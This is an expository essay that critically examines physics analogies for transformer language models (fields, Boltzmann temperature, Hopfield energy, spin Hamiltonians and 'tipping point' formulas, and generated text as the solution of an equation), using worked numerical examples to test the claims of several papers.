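In models that write text, the mask breaks the third law completely, since "river" can pull on "bank" but not the reverse. In the particle model, if V leaves vectors unchanged, the first hidden state never moves because it averages only over itself, and the second moves towards it. Rigollet leaves out the mask but notes that masked attention behaves in a closely related way. More recently, *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) describes stable separate clusters in masked attention.

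Wang's comparison also matches the field with the wrong part of the model, the matrices. They stay the same for every prompt, but the pull on a hidden state depends on which other tokens are present and where their hidden states are. The matrices are more like a physical law, such as electric force falling off with the square of the distance, and the tokens are like the charges that produce the field. But most transformers have different matrices in each layer, so the law would have to change from one layer to the next.

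The equation also appears outside physics. Geshkovski and colleagues find it perhaps most similar to the Krause model, in which people shift their opinions towards those of others who think like them, and influence need not be mutual. On a circle with β = 0, the equation becomes the Kuramoto model of synchronizing oscillators. Rigollet shows that with unchanged vectors it also matches a version of mean-shift, a statistical method for finding groups in data. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) describes the clustering using a numerical algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix. The shared mathematics gives no more reason to think that words exert forces than that they hold opinions.

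### Information gravity and semantic fields

Other proposals borrow the vocabulary of fields without comparable results. Vyshnyvetska (2025), in *Information Gravity*, proposes that a query has an "information mass" that bends the space of meanings and attracts certain tokens. The mass is a weighted sum of the query's entropy (a measure of uncertainty), its connection to the earlier conversation and its novelty. The potential of a token t is

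Φ(t) = −log P(t)

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives the token. Vyshnyvetska then writes the probability of choosing a token as exp(−Φ/T) divided by the sum of such terms over all tokens, which is the form of the Boltzmann distribution from the physics of heat.

At T = 1, this calculation only undoes the previous one. The probabilities 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05 for "flooded", "closed" and "lent" give potentials of 0.31, 1.51 and 3.00, and the second formula turns these back into the original probabilities. Other values of T adjust the probabilities as programmers usually do before sampling from a model. The information mass appears in neither formula, so doubling it would change nothing, whereas doubling the earth's mass would double its gravitational potential.

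Vyshnyvetska defines information gravity as the downhill slope of Φ, but a slope requires a continuous space, and the model assigns probabilities only to separate tokens. The natural way to fill the gaps is to extend the formula for logits to every possible output vector u. If h is the final hidden state, this gives Φ(u) = −h·u plus a constant. The slope is the same everywhere, so the force is h at every point, or (3.0, 0.3) in the river bank example. Φ is therefore an evenly tilted plane, not the "gravitational well" that Vyshnyvetska describes.

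Vyshnyvetska also predicts that ambiguous, novel queries with a lot of context will produce more hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as facts. The article includes suggestions for testing this but no experiments. The prediction does not follow from the formulas for the potential, because they leave out the mass. Even a positive result would therefore show only that such queries cause errors, which other theories could explain equally well. Vyshnyvetska does warn against treating the analogy as a literal physical model.

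*Language as Mathematical Structure* (Vartziotis, 2026) gives each word a field that weakens with distance from the word's position in a space of meanings. A phrase's field is the sum of its words' fields plus terms for the interactions of pairs and triples of words. Vartziotis calls this semantic field theory and presents transformers as evidence for it, but does not specify the functions that determine how the fields weaken and interact, or the constants that set their strength.

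Vartziotis also asserts the link with attention without deriving it, writing that attention weights "can approximate" the interaction between fields. A separate formula for how context changes a word's vector does resemble attention, because it already contains a softmax. The formula for the field of a phrase gives "house boat" and "boat house" exactly the same field, because swapping two words only swaps the terms of a sum and the factors of a product. A transformer can distinguish the two phrases by the positions of their words.

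Vartziotis lists four predictions and acknowledges that extensive testing remains to be done. One prediction is that people should process words together faster if their fields overlap. A test would first need a definite position, strength and width for each word's field. Without these, an experimenter who found no effect could not tell whether the theory was wrong or the fields were badly chosen.

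## Energy: tokens as interacting spins

The Boltzmann distribution, which Vyshnyvetska borrowed for information gravity, has exactly the same form as softmax. It describes a physical system that exchanges energy with surroundings at a steady temperature. If the system has states with energies E₁ to Eₙ, the probability of finding it in state i is

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/kT) / (exp(−E₁/kT) + … + exp(−Eₙ/kT))

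where T is the temperature in kelvins and k, Boltzmann's constant, converts kelvins into energy. States with less energy are more likely. Writing the logit zᵢ for −Eᵢ/kT turns this formula into softmax. In the river bank example, "flooded" has the highest logit and so corresponds to the state with the lowest energy. "Closed" has a logit 1.2 lower, which puts it 1.2 kT higher in energy, and it is 3.3 times less likely. A molecule at 300 kelvins with two states 0.031 electronvolts apart would have the same odds.

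### Temperature without heat

Programs that sample from a language model usually let the user divide all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax. The temperature changes the probabilities in the example as follows.

| Temperature | flooded | closed | lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.08 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

As the sampling temperature T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, just as a cooling physical system settles into its lowest-energy state. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, varied the temperature of GPT-2 on 20 prompts. Between T = 0.1 and T = 2.5, the average entropy of the next token rose from about 0.2 to about 14 bits, and the probability of the top token fell from about 0.95 to about 0.02. They take this as evidence that the setting works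 like temperature in physics. But entropy must rise with T for any fixed logits that are not all equal, so the experiment could hardly have come out differently. The softmax formula also guarantees, for a finite vocabulary, that the change is smooth, as they observed, with no sudden transition like melting.

The two formulas have different origins. In physics, the exponential comes from the system's surroundings, called a heat bath. When a small system takes energy E from the bath, the number of ways to arrange the bath's particles is multiplied by exp(−E/kT), which makes high-energy states rare. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) likens setting the sampling temperature to placing the model in a heat bath, but nothing in the program exchanges energy. Programmers chose the exponential and can replace it, as in Solar Open 2, which leaves softmax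 out of some attention layers.

Sampling temperature also has no units. Doubling every logit and doubling T leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a temperature of 0.7 can have different effects in two models. By contrast, two bodies at 300 kelvins exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. A physicist can measure a molecule's energy levels with light and its temperature with a thermometer, and use the Boltzmann distribution to predict how often each state occurs. For a language model, the "energies" are the logits with a minus sign. As with Vyshnyvetska's potential, any list of positive probabilities can be written in Boltzmann form, so the fit alone is not evidence of anything physical.

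Attention also contains a softmax, with √d in place of the temperature. The model uses the resulting weights to average over all positions, not as chances of picking one at random. Bhattacharjee and Lee confuse the two softmaxes at one point, dividing GPT-2's output logits by √d, which is 8, although GPT-2 uses that divisor only inside attention. With it, "flooded" would be just 1.16 times as likely as "closed".

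### Hopfield's network

Energy is more useful in the network that John Hopfield derived from the Ising model in 1982. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and a weight Wᵢⱼ sets the influence of unit j on unit i. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the energy of a state q as

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ

In the simplest version, the network updates one unit at a time. To update unit i, it adds up Wᵢⱼqⱼ over all the other units and sets qᵢ to the sign of the total. Suppose the weights are symmetric, so that Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ, and no unit influences itself. Changing qᵢ by Δqᵢ then changes the energy by −Δqᵢ times the total. A unit only flips to match the sign of its total, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing.

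This lets the network act as a memory. To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), set each Wᵢⱼ to the product of the pattern's entries i and j. If the network starts at (1, 1, −1, 1), with the last unit wrong, that unit gets a total of −3 and flips, which recovers the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6. The weights must be symmetric. If unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1, they keep flipping forever, so no energy function can fall at every step.

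Hopfield's original network can hold only a limited number of patterns. Later researchers changed the energy function so that the capacity grows much faster with the size of the network, often exponentially. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the state q is a vector of ordinary numbers. For stored patterns x₁ to xₙ, its energy, apart from a constant, is

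E(q) = ½ q·q − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·q)

and its update replaces q with a weighted average of the patterns:

q → Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where p = softmax(βx₁·q, …, βxₙ·q)

The update cannot raise the energy. The second term of E curves downward in every direction, so a flat surface that touches it at the current q lies on or above it everywhere else. Replacing the second term with this surface gives an approximation that equals E at the current q and is never below it. The update moves q to the lowest point of this approximation, so E there is no higher than it was before.

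With β = 1/√d, the update is the attention formula. In the river bank example, the patterns are the three keys, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and q is the query (2, 0). One update gives about (1.7, 0.2), the same average that the attention head computed, and lowers the energy from −2.37 to −2.45.

Attention matches the Hopfield update only under certain conditions. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* states the match for a single head whose matrices leave vectors unchanged, so that each pattern is both key and value. Ramsauer and colleagues also allow learned query and key matrices and multiply the result by the value matrix afterwards, but the energy argument covers only the step before that multiplication. A Hopfield network also repeats its update with the same patterns until it settles. A transformer layer takes one step, adds the result to the hidden state and passes it to a layer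 with different matrices, so no single energy falls from the first layer to the last.

Still, the equality is exact under these conditions, and it has led to new layer designs. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) places the classic and modern energies in one family and notes that the link to attention led researchers to design Hopfield layers to replace multi-head attention. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes ordinary attention as a more general Hopfield network in the limit where some variables adjust so fast that they are always in balance with the rest. Dropping this assumption gives a new kind of attention layer.

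The patterns stored in this "memory" are the vectors of the tokens in the prompt, which the model computes afresh for each text. The result therefore describes how a model looks things up in its prompt, not how it remembers its training data.

### Two tokens as two spins

Hopfield's units resemble magnets that can point only up or down. In *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), the physicists Frank Yingjie Huo and Neil Johnson instead compare whole tokens to magnets that can point in any direction. Electrons and many atoms act like tiny bar magnets, and physicists represent each one by an arrow called its spin. In the Heisenberg model of a magnet, two spins S₁ and S₂ have the energy −J S₁·S₂. If J is positive, the energy is lowest when the spins point the same way.

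Huo and Johnson treat each token's embedding as a spin. Attention scores token i for token j by the product SⱼWSᵢᵀ, where W combines the query and key matrices. With a minus sign in front, this is

H(Sⱼ, Sᵢ) = −SⱼWSᵢᵀ

which has the form of a Hamiltonian, the function that gives a physical system's energy, for two interacting spins. Softmax then turns these energies into Boltzmann weights. Adding up the resulting averages over all positions gives a vector N, which Huo and Johnson compare to the average magnetization of a material. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with N. The announcement George Washington University's *New Study Cracks the Code Behind AI’s Mind* compares attention to "two spinning tops working together", although nothing in the equations spins.

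In a magnet, the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of the spins, which fluctuate with heat, whereas in attention the vectors stay fixed during the calculation and the weights are spread over a token's possible partners. A pair of tokens can also have two energies, depending on their order. For the matrix W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] from the discussion of forces, the energy of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is −1 in one order and 0 in the other. A Hamiltonian has to assign each state a single energy, so the comparison is exact only when W is symmetric.

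The Potts model may suit language better than a model that treats words as arrows. In the Potts model, each site of a material takes one of several separate values, so a site's value can be the word at that position. Bhattacharjee and Lee cite a result by Rende and colleagues that a single attention layer learns exactly what a generalized Potts model would predict for one site from the values at the others, if the parts of the vectors that encode words stay separate from the parts that encode positions.

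### A token that wins by its length

Huo and Johnson illustrate their theory with a vocabulary of four tokens, each a vector of three numbers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Second number | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Third number | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The prompt is ACB, and the learned matrices leave vectors unchanged. A has a dot product of 0.14 with itself, 0.34 with C and 0.24 with B. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, which are used to average the three vectors. Repeating this for C and B and adding the three averages gives N = (1.33, 1.00, 1.44).

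| Token | Length | Dot product with N | Divided by length | All vectors at length 1 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.76 | 2.04 | 2.75 |
| B | 0.73 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.72 |
| C | 1.05 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.70 |
| D | 1.52 | 2.86 | 1.89 | 2.30 |

D has the highest score, 2.86. Huo and Johnson call this number a probability, but it is greater than 1 and works like a logit. They describe D as an attractor because once D is in the text, N shifts further towards it, so the model picks D repeatedly.

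However, D ranks first only because its vector is the longest. The fourth column shows how well each vector lines up with N regardless of the vector's own length, and there C ranks first and D last. If every vector is given a length of 1 before N is computed, as in the last column, A ranks first and D is again last. A spin can change direction but not length. Atoms of different elements can have spins of different sizes, so one could treat D as a bigger magnet, but the theory gives no physical reason for its size.

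The model still repeats itself when all vectors have length 1. It picks A, and adding another A to the text makes it pick A again. So the attractor effect doesn't depend on vector length, but it is still a property of four invented vectors. Other researchers trace repetition in real models to attention heads that copy earlier text.

In a real language model, a token whose vector in the last matrix is long can get a high logit even if the vector points somewhat away from the hidden state. Huo and Johnson's arithmetic may therefore capture something true about language models, but tokens differ from spins in this respect. *Physical Transformer* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brings the comparison closer to physics by setting every spin's length to 1 and allowing W to be made symmetric. It then adds terms for the parts of the computation that no Hamiltonian covers. Its tests were simple problems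 in integration and dynamics, so it is unclear whether this approach helps to describe language.

### How an answer tips

Huo and Johnson also wanted to explain why a model can begin a response well and then turn to something false or harmful. In April 2025 they posted a formula for when this turn happens, which they call the tipping point, and in August they derived it for a system of spins. In the August version, B stands for good content and D for bad, the prompt is a single token A, and the model always picks the top candidate for the next token. Unlike the derivation in their first paper, this one uses attention only at the last position, as a language model does when it predicts a token.

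Suppose the model has written n copies of B. The query is now the last B, so A gets a weight proportional to exp(A·B), and each B gets one proportional to exp(B·B). D overtakes B when

exp(A·B) (A·D − A·B) + n exp(B·B) (B·D − B·B) > 0

The first term is the prompt's influence, and the second is the influence of the text so far. In their example, A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), omitting a third coordinate that is always zero. After n copies of B, the left side is −0.196 + 0.074n. This is negative for n = 1 and 2 and positive for n = 3, so the output is ABBBD. D then repeats, because D·D is larger than D·B.

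Surprisingly, every B that the model writes pulls the average closer to B but also brings the model closer to switching to D. The reason is again length. D has a length of 1 and B only 0.82, so B·D is 0.71 while B·B is 0.67. If both had the same length, B·D could never exceed B·B, so the second term would never favour D, and a model that started with B would continue with B forever. In this derivation, the delayed tipping that Johnson and Huo warn about therefore cannot happen between spins of equal length.

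Their formula is correct for the simplified attention head and gives a definite number, but a real model also has many layers, feed-forward steps and learned matrices. In later work, Huo and Johnson refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version. Experiments are needed to determine whether the theory applies to real models.

### The test on GPT-2

Bhattacharjee and Lee ran the first test on a trained language model, GPT-2. They wrote 20 prompts, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", and paired a correct continuation, "Berlin", with a wrong one, "Rome". For each prompt and each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, they multiplied the head's query, key, value and output matrices to calculate how much the head should favour the correct token. They compared this number with the gap between the two tokens' logits in the full model.

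The best match was head 5 in layer 3, with a correlation of about −0.70 across the 20 prompts. The negative sign means the head tended to push against the correct answer when the whole model favoured it. Bhattacharjee and Lee call the head antagonistic and credit the theory with uncovering its role. They also note its output explains 48% of the variation in the model's logit gap.

But they chose this head because it had the strongest correlation of 144. A head picked in advance would show a correlation this strong by chance about 7 times in 10,000. Among 144 unrelated heads, at least one would do so about one time in ten (0.0007 × 144 ≈ 0.1). This correction is somewhat too strict because the heads are related, but the evidence is still far weaker than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests. Testing the same head on new prompts would settle whether the correlation is real.

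The calculation also gave every head the original embeddings, whereas heads in later layers receive hidden states that earlier layers have changed. Apart from that shortcut, it is ordinary transformer arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues had already shown that each head adds its output separately, so one can compute a head's contribution to a logit without treating tokens as spins.

Bhattacharjee and Lee tested for a causal effect by switching off attention heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 wrongly gave "omnivores" a higher logit than "herbivores", with a gap of −0.85.

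| Head switched off | Logit gap |
|---|---|
| None | −0.85 |
| Head 5 in layer 3, the best match | −0.88 |
| Head 0 in layer 0, a control | −1.72 |

Removing the head that the theory had singled out changed almost nothing, while removing the control head, which had a low correlation overall, had an effect 29 times as large. Bhattacharjee and Lee acknowledge in the article that the first effect was minimal and conclude that the model's decision depends on many heads at once. Yet they write in the abstract that switching off the heads most aligned with the theory produced the expected shifts, "confirming a causal link". They kept this wording when they published the article in *Physical Review E* in January 2026, although the experiment does not support it.

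### Nineteen cases out of 21

Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the tipping formula on six small models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They used three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" For each question, they wrote six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six bad ones. They ran the phrases through a model and averaged the hidden states in the second-to-last layer separately for good and bad phrases, which gave vectors B and D. They then predicted whether the model would tip immediately or later.

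The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. However, most of the cases tipped immediately, so always answering "immediately" would have been right in 13, according to the paper. A guesser with a 72% chance of being right on each case would get at least 16 right in about 9% of attempts.

The way they defined an observation weakens the result further. Let C be the average hidden state of the prompt plus the first generated token. They predicted immediate tipping if C·D was at least as large as C·B, but they also counted tipping as having occurred at the first step where that inequality held. Whenever they predicted immediate tipping, the observation therefore agreed by definition, whatever the model wrote after the first token.

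As a more independent check, they also had Claude classify each generated sentence as good or bad. Its labels matched the hidden-state measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the hidden states resembled those of the bad phrases. "Bad" also included sentences that were off topic or had degenerated into repetition, which are common in small models like GPT-2, so the check covered much more than harmful advice.

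The largest test is in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026). It added Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, or learned numbers, making it about 100 times the size of GPT-2. The same three questions and seven models gave 21 cases, and the rule classified 19 correctly. Huo and Johnson did not fit any parameters to the individual models, which strengthens the result because a rule with adjustable settings could easily have matched 21 cases.

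Two caveats, which they mention and leave to their supplement, limit what the 19 cases can show. One of the two answers was much more common than the other, and the cases are not independent. They are three questions repeated over related models with the same phrases, so they contain much less information than 21 separate experiments. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, had reported the same 19 of 21 in May and calculated a p-value of 0.00011, but against a guesser who is right half the time. Against one who is right 72% of the time, as in the February test, the p-value would be about 0.04, even if all the cases were independent.

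The May paper also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The more bad content a conversation already contained, the more likely the next reply was to be bad, while the conversation's length made no clear difference. The paper notes that this analysis used labels on the messages and did not measure hidden states. The result fits the tipping theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some people and topics attract bad replies throughout.

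The July paper contains a more informative experiment. Huo and Johnson measured how widely each layer of GPT-2 spread its attention across each of 360 prompts. They then made one layer at a time attend only to the current position and watched how the model's repetitions changed. Changing layers with narrowly focused attention had little effect, but changing a layer with widely spread attention could make the model repeat a single token endlessly. They found a similar pattern in other models. Unlike the 21 cases, this was an intervention whose outcome did not follow from the definitions, and it links the spread of attention to repetition.

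### What "spin" adds to a dot product

The 21 predictions used a single quantity, x = C·(D − B), where C is the average hidden state of the text so far. A positive x means immediate tipping, and a negative x means later tipping or none. This has the same form as the last step of any language model. The gap between the logits of "flooded" and "closed", for example, is the hidden state's dot product with the difference between their vectors:

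(3.0, 0.3)·(0.5, −1) = 1.2

Johnson and Huo compute a similar gap one layer early, using averages over phrases instead of single tokens. This gap probably contains some information about what the model writes next.

The theory's own history suggests that spins are optional. In August 2025 Johnson and Huo described tipping as a change in a system of spins at a fixed temperature. In February 2026 they presented essentially the same formula as a competition for attention and did not mention spins. In May they compared the tokens to groups of animals that merge and split, and in July they returned to spins. The May and July papers report the same 19 correct cases with the same x. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, put the mechanism in a form that needs neither magnets nor animals: "the dot products of embedded vectors drive a competition between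 output basins". (A basin here is a group of outputs with similar meaning.)

They also calculate x from the full-length vectors. Using only the directions would typically make the differences 10 to 100 times smaller, and they use that version only to flag borderline cases. The predictions thus depend on vector length, a property that tokens have and spins lack.

The physics could still be useful for generating ideas. In their first paper, Huo and Johnson noted that attention compares tokens two at a time, while some physical effects, such as the fractional quantum Hall effect, require interactions among at least three particles. They speculated that attention based on groups of three tokens would make language models more powerful. Researchers could test this by training two models with the same computing budget, one with each kind of attention, and comparing them. None of Huo and Johnson's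 papers reports such an experiment.

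## Solution: generated text as the answer to an equation

An initial-value problem consists of a law and a starting state. The state is all the information about a system needed to determine, from the law, what happens next. The solution is the path from the starting state that obeys the law. For the mass on a spring, the state is its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a mass at its equilibrium point may be moving left or right. The law is the spring's equation of motion, and if the mass starts from rest at a given distance from equilibrium, the only solution is a cosine curve.

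Time can also advance in steps, and the law is then a rule that turns each state into the next. For example, the rule for a savings account that earns 2% a year is "multiply by 1.02", and the solution for a deposit of 100 euros is 100, 102, 104.04 and so on.

Wang does not argue for the comparison between a generated text and a solution, but an argument is easy to supply:

1. A solution is the sequence of states that a law produces from a starting state.
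2. A trained model, together with a rule for picking tokens, is a law for extending a text.
3. The prompt is a starting state.
4. So the text that the model generates is a solution.

Premise 1 is a definition, and the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether premises 2 and 3 are true depends on what counts as the state and the law. Researchers have described language models in three ways that could provide both.

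| What happens | State | Law | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding extends a text | The text so far | Add the most probable token | The finished text |
| Hidden states pass through the layers | The hidden states at all positions | Add each layer's update | The hidden states after the last layer |
| Sampling draws a whole text | None | Texts with higher scores are more probable | A probability for every possible text |

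### Extending the text

Under greedy decoding, both premises hold, because one prompt leads to one text apart from small rounding differences.

The state has to be the whole text, because attention at a new position draws on all the earlier positions. The last hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, but two texts could have the same last hidden state, receive the same new token and still continue differently. *ControlJEPA* (2026) nevertheless describes generation as a rule that combines the last hidden state with the new token. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) acknowledges the problem and uses the entire token sequence as the state. It then approximates the growth of the sequence by a differential equation, although no text lies halfway between "the river bank" and "the river bank flooded".

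Because the text always gets longer, the model never returns to an earlier state, whereas the mass on a spring does with every full swing. Even a model that writes "again again again" is in a new state after each word, so its next token could always be different.

### Passing through the layers

Most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, so computers approximate the solutions in small steps. The simplest way is Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. For dx/dt = −x with x = 1 at time 0, the exact value at time 1 is about 0.37. Euler's method gives 0.35 with ten steps of 0.1, 0.25 with two steps of 0.5, and 0 with a single step of 1.

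*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) points out that a transformer layer's update is the same operation as one step of Euler's method. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) describes standard transformers as having a step length of 1 and traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Weinan E on residual networks, an earlier design whose layers also add updates.

The match by itself means little, because any function G that turns a vector into another of the same length can be written as x + F(x), by setting F(x) = G(x) − x. The step length is also arbitrary, since one could call each step 1/48 and multiply every update by 48. The comparison becomes informative only if neighbouring layers make small, similar updates, as the particle model of attention assumes. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) proves a result of this kind for a simplified network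 whose layers only multiply by matrices close to the identity. As the number of layers grows, the trained weights approach a continuous function of depth. Real transformers have more complicated layers, and training can make neighbouring layers very different, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats the path through the layers as following a law that changes at every step.

Describing the model this way has practical uses. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* spreads a model's layers over many processors, using a method that solves different stretches of a differential equation at the same time. *One Model, Many Depths* (2026) aims to straighten the path of the hidden states so that a trained model can run with fewer layers. If the path is straight for several layers, one longer step can replace those layers. *Truth as a Trajectory* trained a classifier on the path itself to judge whether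 the reasoning in a statement was valid, because standard measures of motion did not work across all models and datasets.

However, the solution here is a set of hidden states that gives the probabilities for a single token, so the program has to solve a new problem for every token in a text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) counts depth and generation as separate "clocks" and adds training as a third. The weights are the state in training, but in the other two they are part of the law that determines how the state changes.

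### Weighing whole texts

Wang also writes of "constraints", which suggests a different analogy. A crossword solver looks for words that fit all the clues together. A model could likewise score every possible text by how well it meets a set of requirements, and make texts with higher scores more probable. Researchers call this an energy-based model, with the energy equal to minus the score. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that adding two energies combines their requirements, so a text is likely only if its total energy is low.

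Every language model has such an energy. The probability of "flooded again" after "the river bank" is 0.73 × 0.4, and the negative logarithms of the two factors add up to an energy of 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23. But like Vyshnyvetska's potential, this energy is only the probability in another form. Dai and Du fit most of machine learning into the same framework, so calling a language model energy-based hardly distinguishes it from other machine learning models.

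It is less obvious whether a program that picks one token at a time and never revises can generate text according to scores for whole texts. Linguists faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when, according to *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating language with direct descriptions of what those procedures seemed meant to achieve. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025), Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove that the two kinds of description are equivalent for language models, at least in principle.

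Suppose that a text consists of an article and a noun and that the whole texts have these scores:

| Text | Score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 3 | 20.09 | 0.68 |
| a pear | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 |
| a apple | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| an pear | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The right article depends on a noun that does not exist yet. To get the same probabilities one token at a time, the model needs the following logit for a token y after the text s:

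q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

Here r is the part of the score that belongs to the token itself, and V summarizes all the ways the text could continue. V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over the possible next tokens, and it is zero once the text is complete. In the example, the articles have no score of their own, so r is 0 for both. V is log(20.09 + 1), or 3.05, for "an" and log(7.39 + 1), or 2.13, for "a". Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. After "an", "apple" has a probability of 0.95, so the probability of "an apple" is 0.72 × 0.95, or 0.68, as in the table.

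Next-token logits can be converted to scores for whole texts and back, but the two directions require very different amounts of computation. Converting logits to scores takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the text length. For the reverse, the number grows exponentially with the length. Solar Open 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, which gives about 10⁵³ possible texts of ten tokens. In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) compares normalizing to paying a debt, either in instalments, with one softmax per token, or all at once.

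Training avoids the conversion, which takes a lot of computation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token model and the best possible whole-text model, trained on the same texts, assign the same probabilities. They checked this with tiny transformers, for which they could add up the scores of all possible texts, and both kinds of model reached the same minimum error.

The proof treats a model as a table with a separate entry for every possible text so far. A real transformer has to estimate V from a limited number of weights, and Blondel and colleagues note that this may be hard because V depends on every possible future. If each logit is wrong by at most ε, their bound on the difference between the two distributions is 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens, which grows with length. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, object that next-token training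 forces a model to commit to one choice at every step without exploring alternatives. Blondel and colleagues reply that the training objective doesn't cause the problem, because its optimum already takes the future into account. The difficulty is in reaching that optimum. Their theorem therefore shows that next-token prediction allows planning, but it doesn't show how much a given model plans.

### Why being a solution is not enough

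Of the three descriptions, greedy decoding fits the original argument best, but the argument works equally well for almost any program. If a calculator adds 7 each time someone presses a key, its output is a solution to the rule "add 7". The output of a random word generator can also be a solution to a rule. For example, a generator could number eight words from 0 to 7 and find each new number by multiplying the last one by 5, adding 3 and taking the remainder after division by 8. If it starts at 1, the only solution begins 1, 0, 3, 2, 5. The words with those numbers could be "river lent the again closed", so the only solution to a rule can be nonsense.

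A law of physics also has content beyond any one solution, so physicists can measure gravity between weights in a laboratory and use the result to predict a planet's orbit. The prediction can be wrong. Newton's law gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, for example. A language model's output cannot depart from the model's rule, except through an error in the computation, because the rule is the trained network itself. An unexpected token shows only that the network produces that token. Researchers who train a transformer on planetary orbits can compare it with Newton's law, but nobody has an equivalent equation for language in general.

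Sampling weakens the claim further, because the prompt and the weights no longer determine the text. Including the random seed in the starting state would restore a single solution, but that solution would depend on more than the prompt and the weights. The law could instead include chance. Physicists describe a pollen grain in water with an equation that contains random kicks, and its solution gives a probability for each path. In this sense, the solution is the distribution over possible texts, and the generated text is one sample from it.

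### A false sentence that solves the equation

Suppose a model has only two candidates after "The capital of Australia is": "Sydney", with a logit of 2.0, and "Canberra", with 1.5. Greedy decoding picks "Sydney" because its logit is higher. The resulting sentence is false, but it satisfies the decoding rule. If further training raised the logit of "Canberra" to 2.5, the true sentence would be the solution. You can check either solution by comparing the two logits, without knowing anything about Australia.

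The other two descriptions give the same result. The layers can carry out every step correctly and arrive at a hidden state that favours "Sydney". In the description of whole texts, softmax gives the false sentence a probability of 0.62 and the true one 0.38, with energies of 0.47 and 0.97. People often write true things, so a model trained on their writing will often produce true sentences, but its training rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true.

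Developers can add truth as a constraint if they have a way to check it. After the initial training, they often train a model further with a reward for good answers. Blondel and colleagues show that, in the usual version of this method, the ideal probabilities are found by multiplying each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescaling so that they sum to 1. A reward of 3 for "Canberra" would raise its probability from 0.38 to 0.92. If the checker mistakenly gave the 3 to "Sydney" instead, "Sydney" would rise from 0.62 to 0.97, and the result would solve its equation just as well.

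In physics, too, an orbit under a force that falls off as 1/r³ can solve its equation exactly even though no planet moves that way. Physicists trust a solution because they have tested the law against measurements.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam took this kind of triviality much further, arguing that every ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, even following the model's rule would not distinguish a computer from other ordinary objects.

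Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes Putnam's construction. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. The example uses an automaton that alternates between A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation and other influences keep changing it. Putnam therefore groups its states by the minute, labelling those in odd minutes A and those in even minutes B. With these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. Someone could likewise label the rock's states "the river bank", "the river bank flooded" and so on, and claim that the rock is writing.

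The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reports the philosopher Jack Copeland's objection that whoever makes the labels has to know the computation beforehand. Someone who didn't already know the next word therefore couldn't learn it from the rock.

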